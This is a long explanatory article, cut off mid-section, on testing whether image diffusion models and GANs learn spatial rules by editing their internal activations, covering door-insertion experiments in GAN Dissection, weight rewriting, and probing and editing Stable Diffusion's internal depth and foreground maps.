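# Breaking learned visual rules inside diffusion models to test their spatial understanding

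## How diffusion models make pictures, and what breaking a visual rule can show

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, Imagen, DALL-E 2 and FLUX all work this way. Their pictures mostly follow the regularities of the visible world, such as doors sitting in walls, distant cars appearing smaller than near ones, and shadows falling on the side away from the sun. It is hard to tell from the pictures alone whether a model has learned these regularities as rules or repeats arrangements from its training data. To investigate, some researchers interrupt a model while it is making a picture, overwrite part of its internal record of the scene, and compare the result with the picture it makes without interference. This requires full access to the model's internals, so most of the work uses open models, many of them small or several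 years old.

### From noise to a picture

The network at the centre of a diffusion model has one task, which is to estimate noise. During training the developers take a real picture x₀, mix in random noise ε, and give the network the mixture. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, write the mixture as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls towards zero as the step number t rises, so that the highest steps are almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and puts out an estimate of ε, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. Nothing in this objective refers to depth, doors or shadows. If a model comes to represent such things, it does so because they help to separate picture from noise.

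To make a new picture, the model starts with noise. It estimates the noise, removes some of it and repeats the process on the result. Peebles and Xie used 250 rounds in their evaluations, while the fastest current models need four or fewer. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise and any noise the procedure adds later. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture, and the experiments depend on that repeatability.

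Most of these models don't work on pixels directly. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. All the denoising happens on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. In Peebles and Xie's models, a 256 × 256 pixel colour picture becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, which cuts 196,608 values to 4,096. The latent keeps the picture's layout, so the cells at its upper left correspond to the upper left of the finished image. An experimenter can therefore target an edit at a particular part of the image.

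### The two common networks

When Peebles and Xie wrote, nearly every image diffusion model used a U-Net. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the grid in stages and the second half enlarges it again, while skip connections carry detail directly from each early stage to its later counterpart. In Stable Diffusion v1, the grid goes from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8 and back. Convolutions do much of the computation, and because they compute each position from its close neighbours, they handle texture well but relations between distant parts of a scene poorly.

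Attention layers supply those relations. In self-attention every position in the grid produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights, and gives each position the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with d the length of the vectors. The position where a shadow will fall can thus draw on the position of the sun in a single layer, however far apart the two are. Cross-attention uses the same formula, except that only the queries come from the picture. The keys and values come from the prompt, which a separate text encoder has already turned into vectors, and so the words of the prompt can influence some places more than others.

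Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. This network cuts the latent into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), adds a code for the patch's position, and passes all the tokens through a stack of attention blocks. With patches of 2 × 2 cells, a 32 × 32 latent gives (32/2)² = 256 tokens. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, put the prompt and picture tokens into one sequence, so one attention operation relates patches to each other and to the words. Most leading models now have this design, according to *TIDE* (2026).

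Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) is a current example, with 3.8 billion parameters and 48 such blocks. It takes 20 denoising steps, or four in its fast version. A separate language model first rewrites the user's request as a longer prompt, so holding the prompt fixed in a system like this requires fixing the rewritten text.

### Activations, and when an edit takes hold

Activations are the numbers a network computes at its layers while it makes a picture. The network computes new activations at every layer and every denoising step, while its weights stay the same after training. At one much-studied layer of SDXL-Turbo, a fast model related to Stable Diffusion, the activations form a 16 × 16 grid with a long vector at each position.

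An internal edit changes a model's activations during generation without changing its trained weights. The experimenter pauses the network at a chosen layer, overwrites some of the activations, and lets it continue. The edit affects the later layers, which compute from the altered activations, and all later steps, because each step starts from the latent the previous step produced.

A diffusion model settles the overall layout of a picture first, and by the time a viewer could recognise the scene, it may be too late to rearrange it. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) moved foreground objects in Stable Diffusion v1 by editing activations in the first five of 15 denoising steps. Edits in later steps could not effectively change an object's position. Kamb and Ganguli's (2024) measurements in much smaller networks, reported in *An analytic theory of creativity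 in convolutional diffusion models*, may explain why. The update at the central pixel depended on a wide area around it early in generation, but on a window less than about five pixels across near the end.

### What counts as a visual rule

A visual rule is a regularity that links parts of a picture. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the conditional distribution p(y | x), where x and y are features of the picture. For example, if x is the height of the sun and y is the length of a shadow, the rule gives the probability of each shadow length for a given sun height. This definition covers both the laws of optics and the ways people usually build things. A door in a tree is physically possible, for instance, but very improbable given the tree.

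Rules differ in how much they fix. A coarse rule fixes only an order or a side, and a fine rule fixes an exact quantity. Han and colleagues drew simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow that contain one of each. The coarse rule puts the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole. The fine rule puts the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow on one straight line, which gives

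l₁h₂ = l₂h₁

Here l₁ is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h₁ is the height of the sun above the pole's top, h₂ is the height of the pole, and l₂ is the length of the shadow. If a pole is 4 units high, and the sun is 3 units to its left and 6 units above its top, the shadow must run 3 × 4 / 6 = 2 units to the right. A shadow running 5 units to the right follows the coarse rule but breaks the fine one, and few viewers would notice.

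### Three explanations of a correct picture

If a model draws a brick house with the door in the right place, at ground level in the front wall, there are at least three possible explanations for the placement.

The simplest explanation is that the model has stored a training picture of such a house and reproduces it. In theory, a perfectly trained model would do this. Kamb and Ganguli explain that the ideal denoiser for a finite training set weights every training picture by the probability that the current noisy input came from it, then moves the input towards the weighted average. The nearest training picture gets the most weight, so the input moves closer to it, which increases its weight further, until only that picture remains. Actual models mostly stop short of this. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a model reaches good image quality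 at one point in training and begins to reproduce its training samples only later, so developers can stop in between.

Diffusion models do sometimes reproduce stored pictures, however. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 images for each caption, and found 109 near-copies, or about 0.03% of the pictures most at risk. For Google's Imagen, it found 23 among the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures, a much higher rate, though from a narrower selection. The criterion was strict, so a new but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama did not count. Copying of whole pictures is still too rare to account for most correct doors.

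The second account is recombination, in which the model may have learned no complete house, only familiar fragments (door frames, courses of brick, the strip where a wall meets the ground) that it joins wherever their edges agree. Kamb and Ganguli worked this out exactly for networks built only from convolutions. Their smallest example uses a training set of one all-black and one all-white picture. From these two, a generator that looks only at 3 × 3 windows can produce a huge number of new black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. Their theory also predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional models on four small datasets, with a median r² (the share of variation explained) of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each. It reproduced the models' mistakes too, such as trousers with three legs.

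The theory's fit fell to about 0.77 for a network with self-attention, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Kamb and Ganguli describe attention as carving coherent objects out of the mosaic. They leave open how it does so, and the question applies to every large text-to-image model, since all of them have attention.

The line between copying and recombining is not sharp. *Memorisation* includes reproducing parts of training pictures as well as whole ones, and *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that copied parts are harder to detect. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that a model can lean towards the most common sub-features of its data even if training stops before full memorisation. A door in a brick wall is among the most common sub-features in photographs of streets.

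On the third account, the network computes an internal variable, a pattern of activations that represents some property of the scene, and uses it to determine other parts of the picture. For example, some activations might represent a wall's location, distance and angle, and later layers might use them to compute whether a door can appear there and how to draw it. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether doors and trees emerge as "pure pixel patterns" in an earlier kind of image generator, or whether the network contains "internal variables" that correspond to them.

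The finished house fits all three accounts equally well, and so would a thousand more good houses, because each account predicts good houses wherever the training data contains many of them. Always following a coarse rule, such as putting the sun and the shadow on opposite sides, proves little for the same reason. Han and colleagues point out that the training data never shows them on the same side, so a model that merely stays close to its data will follow the rule too. All three accounts could also be true of one model, which might copy a famous logo, assemble a hedge from fragments and compute the perspective of a road.

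### The logic of the test

To separate them, the experimenter generates a picture, then generates it again with the same prompt and starting noise but changes one internal variable during generation. Any difference between the two pictures comes from the edit. Chen and colleagues edited the activations that mark the foreground object, a motorbike, and got a series of pictures with the motorbike in different places, all from the same prompt, initial latent and seed.

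Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property such as depth from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but only an edit inside the network can show that the network uses it.

If changing the motorbike's position variable moves the motorbike, that shows the variable controls position, but evidence for a *rule* has to come from parts of the picture the experimenter did not edit. If the experimenter changes the variable for the wall's angle and the door turns with the wall, the network computes the door partly from the wall. A model that replayed a stored photograph would more likely ignore the edit or switch to a different photograph, and a model that only matched neighbouring fragments would repair the seam around the edit and leave distant parts unchanged. These predictions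 are harder to tell apart in practice, since attention can spread any disturbance across the whole picture. Tests of precise rules are less ambiguous, because a random disturbance is unlikely to give a shadow exactly the right new length.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the model's internal depth map, the grid that gives relative distance at each point, and pushed it farther away. In one example the object came out smaller, as perspective requires. But to keep the imposed depth map geometrically coherent, they had already shrunk the object in it, so the smaller size was part of the edit. In other examples the distant object came out blurred. The blur is better evidence of spatial understanding because nobody had specified it, although it comes from a few hand-made examples without a score.

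### Four outcomes

Often the edit itself breaks a rule by placing a door where no door belongs, or by giving a body a gesture it cannot make. The result tends to fall into one of four groups. The group names used here are descriptive labels, not standard terms, and most papers simply describe their results.

*Suppression* means that the edit leaves no visible trace because later layers cancel it or don't use it. Bau and colleagues saw this when they tried to make doors appear in the sky. It suggests that later layers use the surroundings to filter out what doesn't fit, though an edit that was too weak or came too late would also leave no trace.

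In *adaptation*, the edited content appears in a form that suits its surroundings. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, a 2025 write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a direction in SDXL-Turbo's activations that represents putting one's hands to one's face in distress. Adding it to a monkey produced monkey paws at the face, and adding it to a Minecraft figure produced block arms, with no human hands in either case. Adaptation suggests that the network computes the details from both the edit and its context, which the third account predicts but simple copying does not.

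In *literal rendering*, the opposite case, the model draws the rule-breaking scene as the edit specifies. For example, Goodfire could paint an open mouth with no face around it. Such a result confirms that the edited activations control the content and suggests that nothing later in the network enforces the rule, at least for edits at that layer and strength.

The fourth outcome is *collapse*, in which the picture loses coherence and provides little evidence about any rule. The usual suspicion is that the edit has pushed the activations out of distribution, into combinations unlike those that training made likely. Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026), in *When Geometry Aligns*, describe one way this can happen. If an experimenter mirrors the activations on one path through a U-Net but not on the skip connection that joins it, the network merges two grids with opposite left-right orientations.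 In their tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned with such flips in place, these mismatched edits lowered fidelity. If an edit to a door ruins the picture of a house, the cause may therefore be a clumsy edit, and the result is not evidence about the model's rules for doors.

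## Forcing an object into the wrong place: the door experiments in earlier image generators

In 2018, Bau and colleagues published *GAN Dissection*, in which they tried to put doors in the sky using generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns a random vector into a picture, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated pictures look close to photographs. The generator makes the whole picture in a single pass, so an edit is made once and only the layers after it can respond.

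On the project's website, Bau and colleagues present their results as evidence that the networks have learned, at least in part, to compose scenes from objects rather than only reproducing memorised pictures.

### Finding the units that draw doors

The generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. At every layer, the activations form a grid with many channels, called units. Most of the edits are made at the fourth layer, which has 512 units on an 8 × 8 grid. Each grid location corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels of the final 256 × 256 picture. In a living-room model, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

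To find the units related to doors, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object class, on the generated pictures. They enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture, marked the area where the unit's activation exceeded a threshold, and compared that area with the pixels labelled "door". The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

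with both areas averaged over many pictures. One unit in a dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

A high overlap shows only that a unit is active where doors appear. To test whether units *cause* doors, Bau and colleagues forced them off and on. Forcing a set of units U off (ablation) sets their activations to zero at chosen locations, and forcing them on (insertion) sets the activations to a high constant m. If f stands for the remaining layers and r′ for all the activations left alone, the two resulting pictures are

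x_off = f(0, r′) and x_on = f(m, r′)

The average causal effect of U on an object class c is the difference between them:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the class and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over random pictures and locations. Raw scores for doors would be tiny because doors are rare, so the paper divides by how often the class normally occurs. If doors normally cover 2% of pixels, and cover 6% of the tested pixels after insertion and 1% after ablation, the effect is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 2.5.

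The remaining problem is which units to put in U. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how far the intervention goes for that unit, and adjusted all 512 numbers together by gradient descent to minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term favours a large causal effect. The second penalises high settings, so the settings for units that contribute little end up near zero. The search starts from the overlap scores, and the experimenters then keep the 20 units with the highest α.

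### Doors on walls and in the sky

For the insertion test, Bau and colleagues set the 20 door units in layer 4 of the church model to the same fixed value at one grid location at a time. When the location was on a building, a door appeared whose size, angle, material and style matched that building, even though the edit was identical every time. In an example on the project website, a big stone wall gets a heavy door facing left, while a little hut gets a small curtain door facing right.

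Attempts to insert a door failed in most locations. They worked best where a window already stood, and also worked well on brickwork. Where there was already a door, the edit could make it larger. In the sky and on trees, the generator suppressed the edit and no door appeared.

To trace the signal, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at a sample of locations and measured how much activations changed at each later layer. They divided each channel's change by that channel's average size so that channels with large values would not dominate. The small edit at layer 4 grew into larger changes in later layers, peaking at layer 12. In the final feature layer, the changes were larger for insertions near buildings than near trees or sky.

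Bau and colleagues write that a door added at layer 4 can be "vetoed" later if it doesn't suit the context, which suggests that later layers detect a misplaced door and cancel it. But the measurement gives only the size of the disturbance, which could also be weak because the later layers need wall activations as well as door activations to draw a door, and the sky has no wall activations. In that case, the later layers wouldn't have to cancel anything. Bau and colleagues leave this open, asking in their discussion both why a door can't be inserted in the sky and how the network suppresses the signal.

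### Objects that would not go away

Removing objects also gave uneven results. In a conference-room model, Bau and colleagues zeroed 20 units for each of five object classes and measured how many of the object's pixels disappeared across 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared completely. The type of room also mattered, because windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

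They hypothesize that the difficulty reflects how much choice the model has learned a scene allows. Chairs define a conference room, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. If the hypothesis is right, the models have learned rules about what a scene must contain.

A simpler explanation is that 20 units may be too few to remove some objects. In the living-room model, 65 units matched sofas. If a similar number of units draw the chairs in a conference room, zeroing 20 of them would shrink the chairs without removing them, whether or not the model treats chairs as compulsory. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later provided some support for this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They found that a kitchen model sometimes drew windows while a unit specialised in window parts stayed inactive, which suggests that other units could draw them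 too.

In the same 2020 paper, zeroing the 20 most tree-specific units in the church model cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model represents more of the scene than the visible surface. They may be right, but the edit happens at layer 4, long before the picture is finished, so the later layers could instead have filled the gap with wall because there was wall around it.

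### What a missing door can prove

The empty sky is weaker evidence than it seems that the network has learned where doors belong, because of how the units and the inserted value were chosen.

The value m was the mean activation at places where doors appeared. The search for the 20 units also concentrated on places suited to doors. Half of its sampled locations already had a door, and the other half were places where a door would appear if *all* the units took the door value. Bau and colleagues chose these locations for a practical reason, since most of the sky, grass and trees would have given the search no useful information. The 20 "door units" are therefore those that best produce doors in places suited to them, set to a value typical of places with doors. Their failure in the sky shows that this edit is not enough there, but other units or a higher value might have worked.

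The 2020 paper partly answers this objection. It repeated the test at every grid location in 10,000 pictures, with two changes. The experimenters chose the 20 units only by their overlap with doors, without the optimisation, and forced each unit to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time across all positions and pictures. The inserted values therefore no longer came from door locations, although the choice of units still depended on them. Adding a door to trees or sky was still nearly impossible.

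*Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) gives another reason for caution about fixed values, though it studied a different kind of model: vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. A single simple change to the activations could suppress an object, but inserting one depended on how the concept's activations vary together (their covariance) as well as on their mean. The finding may not carry over to GANs, and a fixed value was clearly enough on church walls. Still, a fixed value might be too crude where the surroundings do nothing to support the object.

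A more demanding test would run the search in the sky itself, with all 512 units available at any strength. If the search found no way to produce a recognisable door without wrecking the picture, there would be a much stronger case that something in the later layers prevents a door from appearing there.

Even that result would not show whether the network has learned a rule or only recombines familiar fragments. Progressive GANs are convolutional, and at layer 4 a window of 3 × 3 grid locations spans 96 × 96 pixels, more than a third of the picture's width. A generator that only joined fragments of that size would also fail to draw a door in the sky, because its training images would contain many doors surrounded by wall and none surrounded by sky. The rule that doors go on buildings is also coarse and has very few exceptions in the training data.

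The experiment is evidence against the replay of whole pictures, because one edit produces a different, matching door on each of several buildings. The match in angle and size is the most interesting result, since that information has to come from the building, but it was not measured. The published scores count door pixels, and the only evidence for the match is a set of examples. The pixel counts could also be wrong, because segmentation networks can fail on odd pictures and might miss a malformed door in the sky.

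### Rewriting the rule in the weights

If learned rules keep doors out of the sky, it should be possible to find and change them. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents the next step, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), as a response to the failed door insertions. In that paper, Bau, Liu and colleagues altered the trained weights of a single layer, which changes every picture the generator makes from then on.

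They treat the layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values:

v ≈ Wk

The key k is the vector of activations at one location, and similar places in different pictures have similar keys. The top of a tower is an example. The value v is a small patch of output activations that later layers turn into shapes, such as a dome. To change a rule, the user assigns a new value v\* to a key k\*, for instance a treetop to the top of a tower. The method then looks for new weights that give v\* for k\* and disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible. For a purely linear layer, the answer is

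W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where W₀ holds the old weights, C summarises how keys vary across pictures, and Λ is a vector that sets the size of the change. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by a single number, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. That number is large for keys that resemble k\* and small for most others, so tower tops change while walls mostly stay the same. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so in practice the method fixes the direction C⁻¹k\* and finds Λ by optimisation.

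The user needs very few examples. In one demonstration, a user pasted a hat onto one horse and pointed out four other horses' heads, after which the model drew hats on horses of many shapes and poses. Neither the training data nor the original model's output contained horses with hats.

In a model that generates churches, Bau and colleagues replaced domes with pointed spires and, separately, with trees. Across 10,000 pictures, 92% of dome pixels changed correctly to spire and 49% to tree. When they instead adjusted all the model's weights towards the same goals, only 41% and 10% changed correctly, and the rest of the picture changed far more.

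The model rendered the trees literally, growing out of towers, which suggests that later layers do not block every implausible combination. The comparison with doors is loose because the church model was a different network, a StyleGAN v2, and the edit was at a different layer. Treetops against the sky are also ordinary, so only the join with the tower is strange.

The example most relevant to spatial understanding comes from a kitchen model. Forcing window units on added windows to a wall and also made reflections appear on shiny tabletops elsewhere in the room, although nobody had edited the tables. Removing the windows reduced the reflections. This is stronger evidence of a rule than the missing doors are, because the change appears away from the edit and in the physically correct direction.

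Bau and colleagues then reversed the relationship. They generated 15 scenes, each with and without bright windows, and marked the distant areas where the reflected light differed. They used optimisation to search for a weight change that would make those areas dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. They limited the change to one direction in one layer, tried each layer in turn, and found that layer 6 worked best. In the modified model, adding windows dimmed the tabletops.

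Changing one direction was enough to reverse the link between windows and reflections, which suggests that the link is fairly compact inside the network. But the optimisation was aimed at this reversal, so its success does not prove that the original rule was stored in that direction. The rule is also coarse. Brighter windows give brighter tables, but the experiment does not test whether a reflection has the right shape or position. The evidence for the reversal is a set of example pictures, without a score.

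Another result is relevant to the chairs that would not disappear. The church model sometimes drew text that looked like stock-photo watermarks, which appeared at the bottom of 26 images in a sample of 1,000. Zeroing the 30 units most closely tied to the text left it in six of these images, and zeroing 60 left it in four but began to distort the buildings. Changing the weights in a single direction removed it from all 26. An object can therefore survive unit ablation even when the model can generate the scene without it, because its representation does not line up with individual units.

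*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later adapted the rewriting method from image generators to networks that classify images, for example to make a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones.

### The door test in diffusion models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the door test in a diffusion model. This would involve forcing the same internal edit at many locations and counting the successes according to what was at each location before.

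The closest study in scale, *HiddenObjects* (Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues, 2026), works from outside the model. It cites the GANs' failure to draw doors in the sky and uses diffusion models to map where objects can go. The researchers gave the model a photograph, marked a box and asked for an object inside it, repeating this for 1,004 boxes in each of about 27,000 scenes. The model sometimes drew the object, sometimes drew something else and sometimes added nothing. On average, about 78 boxes per scene succeeded. In a check on 50 scenes, people selected the successful placements as plausible 73.5% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the failed ones.

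These results show that a diffusion model's output depends heavily on location, but a prompt and a box cannot show which activations are responsible. The study also matched objects by hand to suitable types of scene to avoid implausible insertions, so it mostly tests objects in the wrong place within the right type of scene.

Schouten and colleagues found one hint about the process when they compared the model's noise estimates with and without the object's name in the prompt. The difference was larger in boxes where the object went on to appear. After two of the 20 denoising steps, a threshold on this difference identified 80.4% of the boxes where the object would fail to appear. The pattern resembles the GAN's weaker door signal near trees and sky, and it is likewise unclear whether something suppresses the object or the surroundings merely fail to support it.

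Experiments that add learned features at chosen positions are closer in method, including those in which Goodfire found that painted content adapts to its surroundings. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes its interventions as similar to those of *GAN Dissection*, and David Bau is an author of both papers. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, and added individual features to SDXL-Turbo and related models. Features from one part of the image model were good for editing local details "as long as the context is relevant". This fits the door results, but it is an informal observation, and the paper does not count successes and failures by location.

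A proper repeat would also require choosing how many denoising steps to edit, a choice that doesn't arise with GANs. If the experimenter forces the door features on at only one step, later steps can erase the door, but forcing them on at every step gives the model less opportunity to correct the picture. A door in the sky would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves without intervention.

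## Reading and rewriting the model's internal depth map

The door experiments forced one fixed set of values onto a network. In 2023 Chen and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of edit on Stable Diffusion v1, which had been trained on captioned pictures without any depth measurements. They trained probes to predict a scene's layout from the model's activations, changed the activations until the probes predicted a different layout, and checked whether the picture changed to match.

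Stable Diffusion v1 is now several generations old. Work on newer models supports much of what researchers found with the probes, but no one seems to have repeated the edit in a diffusion transformer such as FLUX.

### Training the probes

Chen and colleagues looked for the depth map and a foreground map, which labels each pixel as part of the most eye-catching object or as background. They generated 1,000 pictures from different prompts and ran two existing networks on them. TRACER outlined the salient objects, and MiDaS estimated depth from each single picture. They then removed pictures that had sexual or violent content, were visibly corrupted (about 10%), lacked depth, such as black-and-white comic art, or had no object that TRACER could find. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to train the probes and 371 to test them. The results therefore describe scenes that the model draws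 well and that have a clear main object.

The probes are linear. At each grid position, a self-attention layer puts out a vector a of c numbers. The depth probe multiplies these by a set of weights W and enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the picture:

d̂ = interp(W a)

The foreground probe has two sets of weights, one for "object" and one for "background", and turns the two scores into probabilities:

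p̂ = softmax(interp(W a))

Training adjusts W until the outputs match the maps from MiDaS and TRACER as closely as possible. Depending on the layer, c is between 320 and 1,280, and the same weights apply at every position. A depth probe has at most 1,280 weights, far too few to work out depth from raw picture content, so the information must already be present in the layer in a simple form. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that probes are restricted to simple functions because a powerful enough probe could make the result trivial. Each property had 240 probes, one for each combination of the 16 self-attention layers and 15 denoising steps.

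The score for the foreground is the Dice coefficient,

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the predicted object area and B the area from TRACER. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The score for depth is the root mean squared error, for which lower is better.

Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, and a probe might find a chance pattern in so many activations. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the model with random weights. They also probed the autoencoder, which converts between latents and pixels, to check whether the latent already contained the depth information.

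| Source of activations | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Randomised network (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first five of the 15 steps, when a person looking at the decoded picture would see mostly noise. In one example the probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS, run on the partly denoised picture, failed until step 11. That comparison is a little unfair to MiDaS, which was trained on clean photographs. The autoencoder's Dice score of 0.15 at step 5 is better evidence that the denoising network adds information that is hard to read from the latent itself.

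Probes on the convolutional layers did worse. They improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, because a 3 × 3 filter then covered a large part of the picture. This makes sense if estimating depth requires comparing distant parts of a scene, as self-attention does.

### Reading layout and depth in newer models

Layout seems to appear early in diffusion models generally. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, inspected the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and found stable object outlines and spatial arrangements early in denoising. They then trained small networks to use the activations to predict how automatic scorers would rate the finished picture. In Stable Diffusion 2, two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the rank correlation between the predictions and the scores from one scorer, ImageReward, rose from between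 0.70 and 0.78 after 10% of the steps to 0.99 after 20%, then stayed flat. Twenty per cent corresponds to three of Chen's 15 steps. This evidence is indirect because the networks predict quality, not depth.

In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) decoded depth from FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer, without changing its weights. They added noise to real indoor photographs, ran FLUX on them and trained decoders on its activations. The depth error was 0.700 with activations from only the last, nearly noise-free stage, and 0.370 with four stages combined. These errors are not comparable with Chen's, because the data and the depth scale differ. In Stable Diffusion v1, by contrast, depth could be read about equally well from any single step after the fifth.

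This evidence does not yet show that FLUX spreads its depth map over time. Part of the improvement comes from an extra trained network that weights each stage at each position, and a version of the full system without it had an error of 0.571. The decoders also have about 36 million trainable parameters, compared with Chen's 1,280. Decoders of that size can compute depth from less processed information, so their success does not show that FLUX contains a ready-made depth map.

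The evidence is more direct for the older models. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's features capture scene geometry, depth, shadows and which object supports which. It also found some failures on materials and occlusion, where one object hides part of another. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) trained linear probes on features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reached a mean overlap score of roughly 0.36 to 0.65 within 30 training steps, against about 0.08 for random noise. Noise is an easier baseline to beat than a randomised network, because the network still receives the picture. The probes were also tested on the same sample they were trained on.

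### Rewriting the map

To find out whether Stable Diffusion uses the information, Chen and colleagues edited it. For the foreground map, the procedure was as follows.

1. Take the object's mask from the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically. The shifted mask d′ is the target.
2. Start generating the picture again from the same prompt and noise, and pause the network when a chosen layer has computed its activations a.
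3. Run the probe p on these activations, measure the mismatch L between its reading and the target, and compute the gradient

   g = ∂L(p(a), d′) / ∂a

   which gives the effect of a small change in each activation on the mismatch.
4. Adjust the activations to reduce the mismatch, and repeat until the probe reads the target map. The weights of the probe and the model stay fixed.
5. Put the new activations back and let the network continue.

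They did this at the self-attention layers in the second half of the U-Net during the first five steps, and made no edits during the other ten. For depth, they shifted the whole map by the same distances, filled the empty strip with the values at its edge, and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. Editing more steps made almost no difference.

A small example shows what the gradient does. Suppose a layer had only two activations at each position, both equal to 1, and the depth probe had weights 0.5 and −0.2. It would read 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the target is 0.8, the gradient raises the first activation and lowers the second in proportion to their weights, and the reading reaches 0.8 when they are about 1.86 and 0.66. With a linear probe, the basic update thus moves the activations at each position along a single direction, the one given by the probe's weights. (The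 optimiser that Chen and colleagues used, Adam, also rescales each activation's update, so the actual path differs somewhat.)

Five random shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits per property. TRACER and MiDaS then produced maps of the edited pictures for comparison with the targets. Editing raised the median Dice coefficient from 0.46 to 0.69 and lowered the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

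The unedited score is as high as 0.46 because the objects are large and still overlap their shifted masks. A square object 330 pixels wide, moved 105 pixels horizontally and vertically, shares (225/330)² ≈ 0.46 of its area with its old position. A perfect score was never likely, because the probes have a depth error of about 0.5 even on unedited pictures. An edit guided by such a probe can hardly be much more accurate than the probe, so 0.63 is a good result.

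The edits show that these activations help to control the layout. If they had only fooled the probe, the pictures would have stayed where they were, and a random disturbance would have had no reason to move objects towards the target. It is less clear how much the effect depends on the exact direction the probe found. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) tests this in a vision transformer, a network that analyses pictures instead of making them. It removes the depth direction w from every activation vector h,

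h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and then does the same with ten random directions. If removing the depth direction does far more damage, the depth signal is concentrated there. Chen and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions.

Such a check matters because a probe can read a property well and still be useless for changing it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. If the activations vary independently along a set of directions, a linear probe gives each direction the weight

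w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the property, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose the network really uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, while another direction hardly varies at all (variance 0.0001) and has a chance covariance of 0.001. Without regularisation the useful direction gets a weight of 0.25 and the useless one a weight of 10. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.24 and 0.01.

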